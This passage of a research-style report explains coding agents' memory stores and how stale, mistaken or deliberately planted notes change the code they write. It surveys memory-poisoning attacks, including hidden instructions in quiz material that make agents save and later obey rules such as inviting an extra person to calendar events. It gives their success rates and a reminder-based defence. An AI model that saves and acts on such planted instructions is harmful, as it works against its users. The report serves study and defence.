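# Memory poisoning in coding agents: how a wrong stored fact changes generated code, and whether agents check it against the source

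## What is a coding agent's memory, and when is it poisoned?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text, to work on an existing software project. When a developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", the agent searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the tests and reports what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are among the best known.

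Many coding agents keep notes about a project and read them back in later sessions, such as the command that runs the tests, the folder that holds the login code, or the function that checks a password. These notes save the agent from working out the same facts again. But a note can be false. A developer may have renamed the function without updating the note, the agent may have misread the code, or, in the worst case, an attacker may have planted the note. Deliberately planting a false or harmful note is called *memory poisoning*. Whatever the cause, the agent may write new code based on the note. Whether it does depends on many parts of the system between the stored note and the new code.

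### The agent loop

The language model in a coding agent cannot open a file or run a test without the *harness*, the software around it that supplies its context, runs its tools and stores its notes. Gu (2026) argues in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* that scores reported for a model often measure the model and harness together. Any finding about how "a model" treats its notes may likewise depend on the harness.

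*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works through a request. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools and the developer's request. The model returns either a final message or a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to carry out an action, such as listing the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness performs the action, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message without a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

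A coding agent can be built with very little code. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent named Ark whose central loop is 18 lines long. Ark has tools to list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests and finish, and it solved 8 of 10 maintenance tasks with the commercial model gpt-5.4-mini. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source agents and found that 7 used this kind of loop as their main control structure, while others followed a fixed pipeline or searched a tree of possible patches. Every agent in the set that gave the model some autonomy let it read, search, edit and run code.

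So an agent can usually test a note against the project. A *live check* means opening, searching or running the current code to test a stored claim before relying on it. The basic loop doesn't require one. Ark's standing instructions require the model to read each file before changing it, a rule Valente added after seeing patches to files the model had never read. But a function that new code calls is often in another file that the agent doesn't need to change, so the rule doesn't cover it.

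All the text for one call has to fit in the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can take in and produce at once. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command outputs, the instruction file, the agent's notes and the system's own instructions. As Valente explains, the model is stateless and retains nothing from the previous call, so the harness has to rebuild and resend the context every time. When the window fills up, Codex and Claude Code replace the history with a shorter summary, which can lose details. A new session starts without the old conversation.

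The model's *parametric memory*, which is what it learnt in training, does carry over. It covers common programming languages and public libraries, but rarely the current name of a function in a private project. For that, the agent has to rely on the code or its notes.

### Three kinds of memory store

Writers use "memory" for several things. In Ark, "memory" lasts for a single run, while *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) sorts the memory of code agents into five types by function. The term *memory store* is narrower and means any text that survives between sessions and that the harness gives back to the model. Three kinds of memory store are common.

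The simplest kind of memory is the *instruction file*, a plain text file in the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads at the start of every session. Developers usually write it, though Claude Code can draft one after exploring the code. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines, but Claude Code loads longer files whole, up to 4 MiB. The text reaches the model right after the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions) as a user message, the same form as something the developer typed. Anthropic calls it "context, not enforced configuration", and the model usually follows it but is not guaranteed to.

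Agents also write their own notes. Claude Code keeps an index file, MEMORY.md, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of it, whichever comes first, into every session. Longer notes go in separate topic files, which load only when the model requests them. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, if the user has switched the feature on, Codex generates notes in the background from earlier conversations and injects them into later ones. OpenAI tells teams to use AGENTS.md for rules that must always apply. In Copilot, according to GitHub (2026), the model calls a storage tool when it finds something worth keeping, and the harness adds the project's most recent notes to the next session's prompt.

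A *searchable database* is useful when the memory is too large to load in full. The harness turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then embeds a query about the current task and fetches the records with the closest embeddings. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems on real programming tasks, uses this method. One model extracts records from transcripts of earlier work, a second model embeds them, and records are retrieved before the agent starts the new task.

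The file format of a memory matters less than how the text reaches the model. It may always load, load when some trigger makes the harness fetch it, or load only when the model requests it. For an experiment with human participants, *MemoSync* (2026) set up one agent with notes in a database and another with notes in a shared MEMORY.md file, and in both cases the harness injected all the current notes at every turn.

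Coding agents may leave stored notes unread when looking them up is optional. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 build a feature in Apache Camel, a large open-source project, with four relevant notes already in a memory store. The agent had lookup tools and written guidance to use them, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness injected notes from the same store, they reached the agent in all three runs. The zero comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence for a general rate. In five other runs, where the store started empty, the agent was equally free to save notes but saved at most one per run, which also suggests that it makes little use of optional memory. A false note that the agent must choose to look up could therefore sit unused for months, while the same sentence in an instruction file is loaded into the model's context every session.

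### Write, retrieve, use

Take a web service that gives every user a login token, a signed string that the browser sends along with each request and that stops being valid after, say, an hour. The project's CLAUDE.md has one line on the subject:

```
This project checks login tokens with validate_token() (auth/tokens.py).
```

The line was true when a developer wrote it. Since then the team has moved to a new function, `verify_token()`, and nobody has touched the note. (In Claude Code an instruction file is the likeliest home for such a line, because Anthropic has the agent's own notes leave out whatever the model could derive from the code.)

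Three things have to happen before the line can do damage. A person or an agent must *write* it to the store. The harness must *retrieve* it, which here means no more than loading the file. And the model must *use* it, by producing a line of code that calls `validate_token()`. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, put the first two into a definition. For them a memory system is a triple

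$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R), \qquad W: \mathcal{C} \to S, \qquad R: \mathcal{Q} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}),$$

where $S$ is the store, $W$ turns the current context into an update of the store, and $R$ takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries, possibly an empty one. They tested general-purpose agents rather than coding agents, but nothing in the definition turns on that. Use falls outside the triple, though an attack in their account succeeds in its aim only if the retrieved entry goes on to influence what the agent does. *MemSecBench* (2026) has a separate name for trouble at this last step, "action binding failure": remembered text becomes a concrete operation without enough validation. Storing or retrieving the text does not yet count.

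Since a false memory has to pass all three steps, the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{wrong code}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{use} \mid \text{retrieve}).$$

As an invented example, if a false note is certain to be in the store, reaches the model in half of all sessions, and leads to a wrong call in 40% of those, then 20% of sessions end with wrong code. An instruction file that loads every time raises the second probability to 1. An experimenter who pastes a false note directly into the context sets the first two probabilities to 1 and measures only the third, so a high failure rate in such an experiment does not by itself predict the rate in ordinary use.

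A wrong stored fact may never affect the generated code. The line about `validate_token()` in a MEMORY.md file might sit below line 200 and never load. The task might not involve the function at all, as with a change to page layout. Or the model might search for the function before calling it and find that the team no longer uses it.

### False, stale and poisoned

A *false memory* is a stored statement that is false about the current code, whatever the cause. A *stale memory* is a false memory that was true when it was written and became false when the code changed, like the line about `validate_token()`. Ordinary maintenance produces stale memories without any attacker, often enough that Anthropic ships a command that checks instruction files for references to files or commands that don't exist. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* warns users that "outdated instructions are worse than none",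 though it offers no measurement. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents can follow a stale file over the code in front of them.

Some honest mistakes are wrong from the start rather than stale. In GitHub's example, an agent notes a convention it sees on a branch (a parallel version of the code where someone tries out a change), but the team never merges the branch, so the note is never true of the main version.

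*Memory poisoning* means deliberately planting a false or harmful memory, whether as an attack or as an experiment. Security papers often define it more narrowly. Dash and colleagues consider only an outsider who slips content into web pages, documents or tool outputs for the agent to save on its own, and they exclude anyone who can edit the memory store directly. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) limits the term to information that an agent later treats as authoritative when deciding who is allowed to do what. Neither definition fits a hostile instruction file in a project, which *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) examines. Such a file can do harm without containing a false statement, for example by recommending that code leave out defensive checks as a house convention.

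Once a sentence is in the context, little information remains about where it came from. The model receives the same words whether a colleague forgot to update them or an intruder typed them. Evidence about stale notes should therefore also apply to how agents use planted ones, although an attacker can choose persuasive wording.

### Descriptions and rules

The line about `validate_token()` is a *description*. It states how the code is, so anyone can check it against the project. "Always check login tokens with `validate_token()`" would be a *rule*. It states what the agent should do, so reading the code cannot show it to be false. Real memory stores mix the two. Anthropic's example entries for CLAUDE.md include a rule, "Use 2-space indentation", and a description, "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`". GitHub makes a similar distinction between repository facts, which Copilot checks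 against the code, and user preferences, for which Copilot has to use its judgment, but GitHub's "facts" also include project-specific rules.

The distinction between rules and descriptions isn't always clear, because a rule often depends on a description. The rule about `validate_token()` only makes sense if the function exists and still does its job. The agent will soon find out if the function has been removed, but if it is still there, the code may not show that the team no longer wants it.

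A description can also have an *anchor*, a record of the exact code against which someone checked the claim, so that later changes can be detected. Copilot's citations are a loose version of this. Each stored fact comes with file names and line numbers, and the harness prompts the agent to look there before applying the fact. Line 12 of a file will still exist after a rewrite, so the agent has to read it and judge whether the fact still holds. Saha's system automatically attaches a warning to a note if the file it refers to has since changed.

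### One note, two outcomes

How much harm the stale line does depends on what became of the old function. In variant A the team simply renamed it.

```python
# auth/tokens.py, variant A
def verify_token(token):
    claims = check_signature(token)
    if claims["expires"] < time.time():
        raise TokenExpired()
    return claims

# new code, written from the note
from auth.tokens import validate_token       # ImportError: no such name
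```

Python stops with an error as soon as it loads the new code; in a compiled language the build would fail. This is a *loud error*, one that stops the build or makes a test fail. The false note wastes some time, but the harness appends the error message to the context, which gives the model good reason to search `auth/tokens.py`, where the correct name appears.

In variant B the team split the function in two and kept the old name for the first half.

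```python
# auth/tokens.py, variant B
def validate_token(token):
    return check_signature(token)            # no longer looks at the expiry time

def verify_token(token):
    claims = validate_token(token)
    if claims["expires"] < time.time():
        raise TokenExpired()
    return claims

# new code, written from the note
from auth.tokens import validate_token
user = validate_token(request.token)["user"] # runs, and accepts expired tokens
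```

Here the new code rejects forged tokens and lets in users who have just logged in, but it also lets in anyone holding a token that expired last month. This is a *silent error*, meaning that the code runs but is wrong. A quick live check doesn't help much, since a search for `validate_token` finds a function of that name in the file the note mentions. The agent would have to read the function body and notice the missing comparison, or see that the rest of the project calls `verify_token()`. Unless a test presents an expired token, every test passes, and the loop that corrected the agent in variant A doesn't catch the error.

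## How do false facts get into the memory?

A note can be false because nobody updated it, because the agent made a mistake, or because an attacker planted it. Researchers have counted stale notes in thousands of public projects and tested planted ones in staged attacks, but they have reported much less about agents' mistakes.

### The code changes and the note doesn't

Developers often write a file for their agents and never update it. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, examined 441 private repositories at 27 companies. (A repository is a project's files plus the history of every commit, or recorded change.) They found AI configuration files, which include instruction files, tool settings and reusable commands, in 217 of the repositories. They analyzed the file history in 196 of those and found that 73.8% of the files had no commit after the first.

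Counts from public projects are somewhat lower. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) puts the share at 67.3% for the instruction files of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) gives 58.5% for 6,145 configuration files, most of them for Claude, and *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) gives 50% for 155 AGENTS.md files. Two thirds of the files in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* were less than six months old, so a single commit may only mean that nothing has needed changing yet. But the code around these files changes quickly. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) reports that projects had received a median of 229 commits since the last update to their instruction files.

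An old note can still be true, since the command that runs the tests may stay the same for years. To find notes that had become false, Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, used DOCER, an existing checker for README files, which introduce a project to human readers. DOCER extracts every word in the file that looks like a name from code, such as a function, a constant or a file path. It then searches for each name in the source code as it was when developers first committed the file and as it is now. It counts a name as stale if it appears only in the earlier code, and as noise if it appears in neither version.

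In a random sample of 356 public repositories, 82 (23.0%) had at least one stale reference in their instruction files. Only 230 of the 18,048 individual references (1.27%) were stale, and the median affected repository had one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the references that DOCER had flagged and judged 32 (64%) to be truly stale. Most of the others were ordinary words that had once appeared in the code. DOCER also misses any reference that developers added in a later edit of the file. Because the method can both overcount and undercount, Treude and Baltes treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

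The method also misses stale notes about names that still exist, which matters more for the generated code. It would flag the note about `validate_token()` in variant A, where the old name is gone, but not in variant B, where the team kept the name and changed what the function does. It therefore finds the notes most likely to cause obvious errors and misses those that cause silent ones. Nobody knows how many instruction files contain statements like the one in variant B.

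Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked a simpler kind of description, the location of files and folders. They extracted 41,090 such claims from 3,602 instruction files. After reviewing a sample by hand, they estimated that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs. They also followed 44,732 claims that were true at first, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 2.6% became false, or about one in a hundred per month. If that rate stayed constant, a project with the median of nine claims would gain about one false claim a year. The real figure is probably lower, because most of the claims that became false did so within a month, perhaps while developers were still rearranging the code.

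Developers or their agents fixed 61% of the stale claims, mostly in the same commit that moved the file. The other 39% were still there at the end of the study, a median of 59 days after the path had disappeared.

About 56% of the real errors were statements that had never been true. Some used the old name of a file that had already been renamed, some described folders that a team had planned but never built, and some named files that seem to be invented. Ghimire and Damian point out that a tool that checks a file when it is written may therefore catch more errors than one that watches for later changes.

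They also looked at 184 rules about which parts of a project may import (load and use) which others. At least 33 (18%) conflicted with the code on the day someone wrote them. One file has a rule against importing the Go library `encoding/json` in business code, although the project did so in 107 places. A rule like this isn't false, but an agent could misread it as a description and wrongly conclude that the project has no such imports. A few files avoid this problem by including a note that the team is still phasing out the old library.

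Large and busy projects have stale notes too, and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* gives dates for several. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a user interface library. For 13 days after that, a file in the same repository still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and instructed agents to skip React 19 patterns. In the repository of Codex itself, an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction, for 24 days, to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers eventually corrected both files. An agent that looks for a missing document will find that it is missing, but an agent that writes for the wrong version of React may get no sign of the error.

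Stale notes have also misled agents in ordinary work. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project where this happened at least twice. In one case, a specification for the combat system still named data fields that the team had migrated to a new system, and the agent sent the damage calculations through the old path. The code looked correct, and the mistake surfaced only in testing.

### The agent saves its own mistake

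An agent's note can be false even if the code never changes. In GitHub's example of the unmerged branch, the agent saw something that was true on that branch and saved it as true of the whole project.

False facts can easily get into the memory because facts about code often come with conditions. Suppose that in the project from variant B, where `validate_token()` no longer checks the expiry time, an agent is working on an internal tool that receives each token seconds after another service has issued it. Expired tokens can't reach the tool, so the agent correctly decides that the tool doesn't need an expiry check. At the end of the session, a model extracts facts worth keeping from the transcript.

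```
In the transcript:  validate_token() is enough here, because this tool
                    only receives tokens issued seconds ago.

In the memory:      validate_token() is enough to check login tokens.
```

The transcript supports the claim that `validate_token()` is enough if the tokens are fresh. The memory records that `validate_token()` is enough but omits the condition, so it is false wherever tokens may be old, including on the public login page. Someone reading only the note can't tell that a condition is missing.

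Dash and colleagues describe two kinds of automatic memory writing in which this could happen. One is *compaction*, in which the harness has the model condense the session's history into the memory store, either when the context window fills up or when the session ends. The model decides what is important enough to keep. Hermes, one of the two agents they tested, compacts its memory at a threshold of 2,200 characters, which is only a few hundred words. With so little room, the model may cut a clause that begins with "because" or "only when". If the harness has already summarised the conversation to free up space, the condition may be gone before the model writes the note.

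The other kind turns a completed task into a saved procedure that the agent can reuse. An agent may save a procedure after it finishes a new sort of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction from the user. Hermes also revises its procedures as it uses them, and it treats every step that ran without an error as validated. This is a poor test because code can be wrong without raising an error. If an agent used `validate_token()` in the wrong place ten times without a failure, it would seem to have confirmed a bad procedure ten times.

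Neither way of writing to memory usually includes a check. Dash and colleagues write that there is typically no validation step between the model deciding to keep something and the system storing it. Copilot's citations point to the lines behind each fact, so a later session can check it, but they don't stop a false fact from being stored.

It is still unknown how often agents save false notes by accident. Dash and colleagues tested compaction and saved procedures with hostile input, so their success rates don't measure accidental errors. Ghimire and Damian provide some indirect evidence. About a quarter of the instruction files in their sample carried visible traces of an agent in the first commit, and the checker failed to find 4.9% of the paths in those files, against 5.5% in the others. Agents therefore seem about as reliable as people at recording where a file is. But a file's location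 is easy to get right and has no hidden conditions, and it is much easier to overstate what a function guarantees and when.

### Someone plants it

An attacker who can edit a project's instruction file can add a false line directly. Without that access, the attacker has to leave text where the agent will read it and get the agent to save the false fact to memory.

Dash and colleagues identify four *write channels*, or ways for an attacker's text to get into the store. The agent may save the text because it contains a direct request to save it, or because the agent has a standing instruction to keep anything relevant and judges that the text qualifies. The text may also survive compaction, especially if the attacker has repeated it, because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Finally, the text may add a harmful step to a task that the agent then saves as a procedure.

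The MPBench benchmark contains 3,240 attacks through these channels. It was tested on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After each attack, a separate judge model checked whether the planted content had reached the memory store. If it had, the agent received a related request in a new session, and the judge checked whether the planted content affected the response.

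| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used later, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used later, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A request that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A plain false statement | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
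| A fake record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a saved procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The plain false statement is closest to a wrong note about a function. Multiplying the two rates in the table gives an end-to-end success rate of about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes. Both used the same model, so the difference must come from the harness. Hermes saves more freely and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent sees a memory only if it calls a search tool. The table's rate of later use therefore depends on both whether the agent retrieves a memory and whether it then uses it, so much of OpenClaw's apparent resistance may come from its agent not looking up the false memories.

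A plain false statement is also hard to filter out in advance. Dash and colleagues tried four defences designed to detect or remove hidden commands in an agent's input. The best caught 84.4% of attacks that contained such commands but 42.5% of those that didn't. A sentence that gives the wrong name for a function contains no command and looks like any other documentation.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) attacked Claude Code and OpenClaw, running both on DeepSeek and Qwen models instead of Anthropic's and testing them on office tasks. Their attack, PMPA, hides an instruction in the material for a quiz question that the user gives the agent. If the attack works, the agent saves a rule for later, such as inviting an extra person to every calendar event. Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In new sessions with the rule in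 memory, Claude Code acted on it 81.7% of the time and OpenClaw 55.5%. Multiplying these averages gives very rough end-to-end rates of 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw, so Claude Code was more vulnerable overall even though it saved the rule less often.

Claude Code saved the rule more often from plain text (91.4% of trials) than from PDFs (61.9%) or images (47.5%). Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the plain text entered the prompt directly, while the agent had to open PDFs and images with a tool and was more likely to treat the result as untrusted. A coding agent also opens project files with a tool, so the lower rates may better indicate how often it would save a rule planted in a source file comment.

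As a defence, they then added a reminder before and after the user's request. The agent was to get the user's confirmation before saving rules from outside sources, and to ask again before disclosing information because of a saved rule. In the calendar task, the reminder cut Claude Code's saving rate from 83.3% to 6.7% when the rule came from a PDF, but only from 96.7% to 84.4% when it came from plain text. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference. Claude Code acted on the rule in 96.7% of sessions with or without the reminder, and OpenClaw's rate went from 97.8% to 96.7%. A later part of the report covers defences that work when a stored rule is used.

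Planted rules also do not reliably lose their effect over time. After five harmless sessions, Claude Code still acted on the calendar rule 93.3% of the time, but the rate for a rule about online forms fell from 86.7% to 50.0%.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls sleeper memories, which do nothing until a related topic comes up in a later conversation. The planted memories were false facts about users, such as invented preferences, rather than about code. The study distinguishes more clearly than the others between saving a memory and later retrieving and using it. When the model controlled its own memory tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the planted memories meant to influence conversations and 91.5% of those meant to influence actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

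Pulipaka and colleagues stored the planted memories alongside harmless ones and had a separate model choose which to load. It loaded 94–98% of the planted memories about actions when the new request was on a related topic and 13–18% when it was not. When a related planted memory was in the context, the six models in the study acted on it in 60–89% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 60%. It rarely saved a planted memory about actions but usually acted on one that was already there. For related requests, the full sequence of saving, loading and acting on a planted memory succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model.

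These rates may not carry over to false statements about code. An agent can't look up whether a user prefers a certain brand, and a rule about calendar invitations can't be true or false, but an agent can check a function name against the project. If agents do check, planted descriptions of code should have less effect once saved than these experiments suggest.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

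Almost all of the attacks on record are demonstrations, though some worked on real products. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated 25 of their successful attacks by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of the 25 worked on each. Because they chose attacks that had already succeeded, this shows that the laboratory results transfer to the products, but not how often attacks succeed in general. Cisco also demonstrated a compromise of Claude Code's memory, known as MemoryTrap, which Anthropic has since fixed.

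Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. The Gemini and Bedrock reports come from security researchers who attacked the systems to show that it was possible. The report from Microsoft's Defender team is the closest to an attack outside research. It describes content that gets an AI assistant to remember a recommendation and repeat it in later conversations, for commercial reasons unrelated to code. None of these reports describes an outsider planting a false statement about a project's code in a coding agent's memory. Where researchers have found false statements in working projects, developers and their agents had left them there by accident.

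## How does a false memory change the code an agent writes?

Suppose the harness has loaded the stale note about `validate_token()`, and a developer asks for a new page that lists a user's invoices. The model needs a function name to write the line that checks the login token. It can take the name from its context window, which includes the note, or from its parametric memory. The note changes the finished code if the model takes the name from it and then reads nothing that leads it to correct the line.

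### Two sources for every fact

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, turn this picture into a count. For each edit they count the facts that the edit needs and that neither source supplies. They call the result *coherence debt*, which in simplified notation is

$$D = | C \setminus (R \cup K) |.$$

Here $D$, the coherence debt of a single edit, is the number of facts in $C$ that are in neither $R$ nor $K$. $C$ is the set of facts the edit has to get right for the task to pass its tests, such as function names and configuration values. $R$ is the set of facts in the model's context when it makes the edit, whether the agent read them or the harness supplied them. $K$ is the set of facts in the model's parametric memory.

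To write the token check for the invoice page, the agent needs to know how Python imports a function and which function this project uses to check tokens. Any current model has the first fact in $K$. Without a note, and before the agent has opened any code, the second fact is in neither $K$ nor $R$, so $D = 1$. A true note adds that fact to $R$ and lowers $D$ to 0.

The score for a false note depends on how "fact" is defined. If the needed fact is any answer to the question "which function checks login tokens?", the false note supplies one and $D = 0$, the same as for a true note. If the needed fact is the true statement about `verify_token()`, the false note doesn't supply it and $D = 1$, the same as for no note. Either way, the false note gets the same score as a case in which the agent behaves differently. An agent with a true note writes the right call, one with no note has to search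 or guess, and one with a false note has a specific wrong answer and less reason to search.

Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their count does not account for two sources that disagree, and they found that agents followed a written coding standard over code that contradicted it. They propose that harnesses record which version of a file each fact came from. This would distinguish a *stale read*, in which the agent relies on an obsolete version, from a missing fact. To test this, they simulated 100 sets of three runs, with the same failed edit in each run of a set but a different cause. The number of reads and edits was identical within each set, so the causes could be distinguished only by the records of each fact's source, its version, and which agent held it.

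### When only the context has the answer

Mohammadi and colleagues tested how much a model depends on its context by inventing four programming libraries, which could not have appeared in any model's training data. The task for each library was to move three files from version 1 to version 2. In the Python library, for example, the class `Schema` became `kestrix.Model`. A program then checked the result against 12 requirements. In the *closed-book* condition, the model received a description of the task but no files or tools. In the other condition, the prompt also contained the library's change log and the source files.

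They ran a similar closed-book test with Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, and then with a copy in which they had changed the names.

| Library | Project facts in the prompt | Useful parametric memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four invented libraries | None | None specific to the library | All 154 trials met 0 of 12 requirements |
| Four invented libraries | Change log and source files | None specific to the library | 299 of 300 trials met at least 9 of 12 |
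| Pydantic | None | Much of the public library | 32 of 36 trials passed the same 53 of 79 tests |
| Pydantic with new names | None | The old names | 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 of 79 tests |

When the prompt included the facts, 213 of the 300 trials met every requirement. The only trial that scored below nine failed because the model wrote a narrative instead of files. The automatic checks test for particular forms in the code, so a high score shows that the models applied the rules they were given, but not that they wrote good software.

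The models had no independent way to check those rules, which were correct only because the experimenters had written a checker to match them. If the checker had expected different names, code that followed the rules would have failed. This implies that the models couldn't have told a false change log from a true one, though that is an inference, because the experiment didn't include false rules.

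A supplied fact also keeps its effect over a long session. In one test, researchers put up to 128,000 characters of irrelevant text between a fact and the instruction that needed it, and Anthropic's Sonnet solved 24 of 24 tasks at every distance. In another, a document stated 16 rules once, and the agent followed every rule through as many as 96 unrelated tasks without reopening the document. These facts were true and the agent saw nothing that contradicted them, but the results give little reason to expect that a false fact from the start of a session will lose its influence as the conversation grows.

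### When the model remembers something else

With the renamed Pydantic library, the name the model learned in training conflicts with the one in its instructions. In a further experiment of 52 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues changed 5, 10 or all 19 names in a set and recorded what the agent wrote for each one.

| Names changed | Only the supplied name | Both names in the same output |
|---|---|---|
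| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% |

In the remaining cases, the agent used names it remembered from training or, once the researchers had changed more than five names, names it made up. With five changes, this leaves about 62% of cases where the agent wrote only the old name. Here the supplied name was right and the remembered one was out of date, so the outdated information came from parametric memory instead of a stored note. Code that mixes the two names will often fail as soon as it loads, because one of them doesn't exist.

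Earlier research on conflicts between a model's own knowledge and the text it is given mostly used question answering. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Each question came with a document in which the researchers had altered the answer. When a model's own answer was correct, it still adopted the document's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Models did this less often when the altered answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had been less confident in their own answer.

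Models usually followed the text in their context in *ClashEval*, but in the 2026 rename experiment they usually ignored it or followed it only in part. Their confidence in what they learned in training may explain some of the difference. Pydantic's names appear in a great deal of public code, so a model has probably seen them far more often than the record in some Olympic event. A program may also use a class name dozens of times, and the model can slip back to the old name at each use, whereas a question has only one answer. The rename experiment therefore adds a kind of failure that can't occur in a single answer, in which the model follows both its context and its training in one piece of work.

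A model won't have seen a private function such as `validate_token()` in training. If confidence in a remembered answer protects a model from a false document, the model has very little protection here, and a false note about a private function should mislead it more easily than one about Pydantic. This is also an inference, since neither study planted a false note about a private project. The agent could discover the error only by reading the project's code.

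A model still has expectations about private code. Mohammadi and colleagues invented a fifth library, in JavaScript, whose new version resembled a common pattern in two other languages. With no facts about the library in the prompt, models from five families most often met 3 of its 12 requirements by analogy. A note claiming that `format_date()` checks login tokens might therefore conflict with a model's expectations. The stale note fits them, because `validate_token()` is an ordinary name for a function that checks tokens, and a developer chose it for that purpose.

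### An old test report can bring back a fixed bug

A stale statement can also lead a model to damage code that is already correct. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, tested this with old *execution traces*, which are reports that list how many tests passed and give details of up to three failures. For each of 27 small Python tasks, they saved one wrong program and one correct program. They gave a model the correct program and some additional text, asked for a revision, and allowed it to return the code unchanged. In one condition, the text was a failure report from the wrong program, presented as if it described the correct one.

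Two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, each did this 135 times per condition.

| Text shown with the correct program | Broken by the 7B model | Broken by the 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current test report | 5 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| No report available | 0 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Neutral text as long as the old report | 2 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| Old failure report | 12 of 135 | 34 of 135 |

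For the larger model, the old report raised the rate of damage by 22.2 percentage points compared with the current one (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0). Gao and colleagues identify only this one of the six planned comparisons for that model as surviving correction for multiple testing.

The result is harder to interpret because the 14B model also broke 17 correct programs after reading neutral text, which had nothing to do with the task. It broke twice as many after reading an old report, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction. The model changed the code in 81.5% of cases after an old report and 77.8% after neutral text, but only 47.4% after a current report. A current report on a correct program shows passing tests, which gives the model a reason to leave the code alone. So the harm probably came partly from the old report's false content and partly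 from the lack of a reason to leave the code alone.

In one task, a function encodes a message by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier, incorrect version moved each letter twelve places. Given the old failure report, the 7B model changed the four back to twelve in all five attempts. The expected outputs in the report were correct and should have supported the number four. The report was false only in implying that the current program had produced the failures.

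The larger model no longer made this mistake, but it broke two other functions in all five attempts at each. With neutral text, it never broke one of them and broke the other in one of five attempts. After old reports, the larger model made errors on 12 of the 27 tasks and the 7B model on 4. The larger model may have been more responsive to stale evidence, but that comparison isn't statistically conclusive either.

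These stale reports appeared within a single exchange, and the model had no tools to rerun the tests. A memory store can hold the same kind of statement, such as a note that the login tests fail because of a bug that someone has since fixed. An agent could rerun the tests before acting on that note. Gao and colleagues tested stale and current reports with tool-using agents on 24 real bugs. In each of four setups, the agents made 288 attempts and produced between 4 and 12 accepted completions, far too few to show whether the age of the reports made a difference.

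### Copying a past success

Some memory stores keep worked examples of earlier tasks. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an agent that saves the request and the steps it took whenever a run counts as a success. For a new request, the harness finds the most similar past requests, by shared words and by embeddings, and places those records in the prompt as demonstrations. The model can then go wrong by doing the new task the way the old one was apparently done, without relying on any particular statement.

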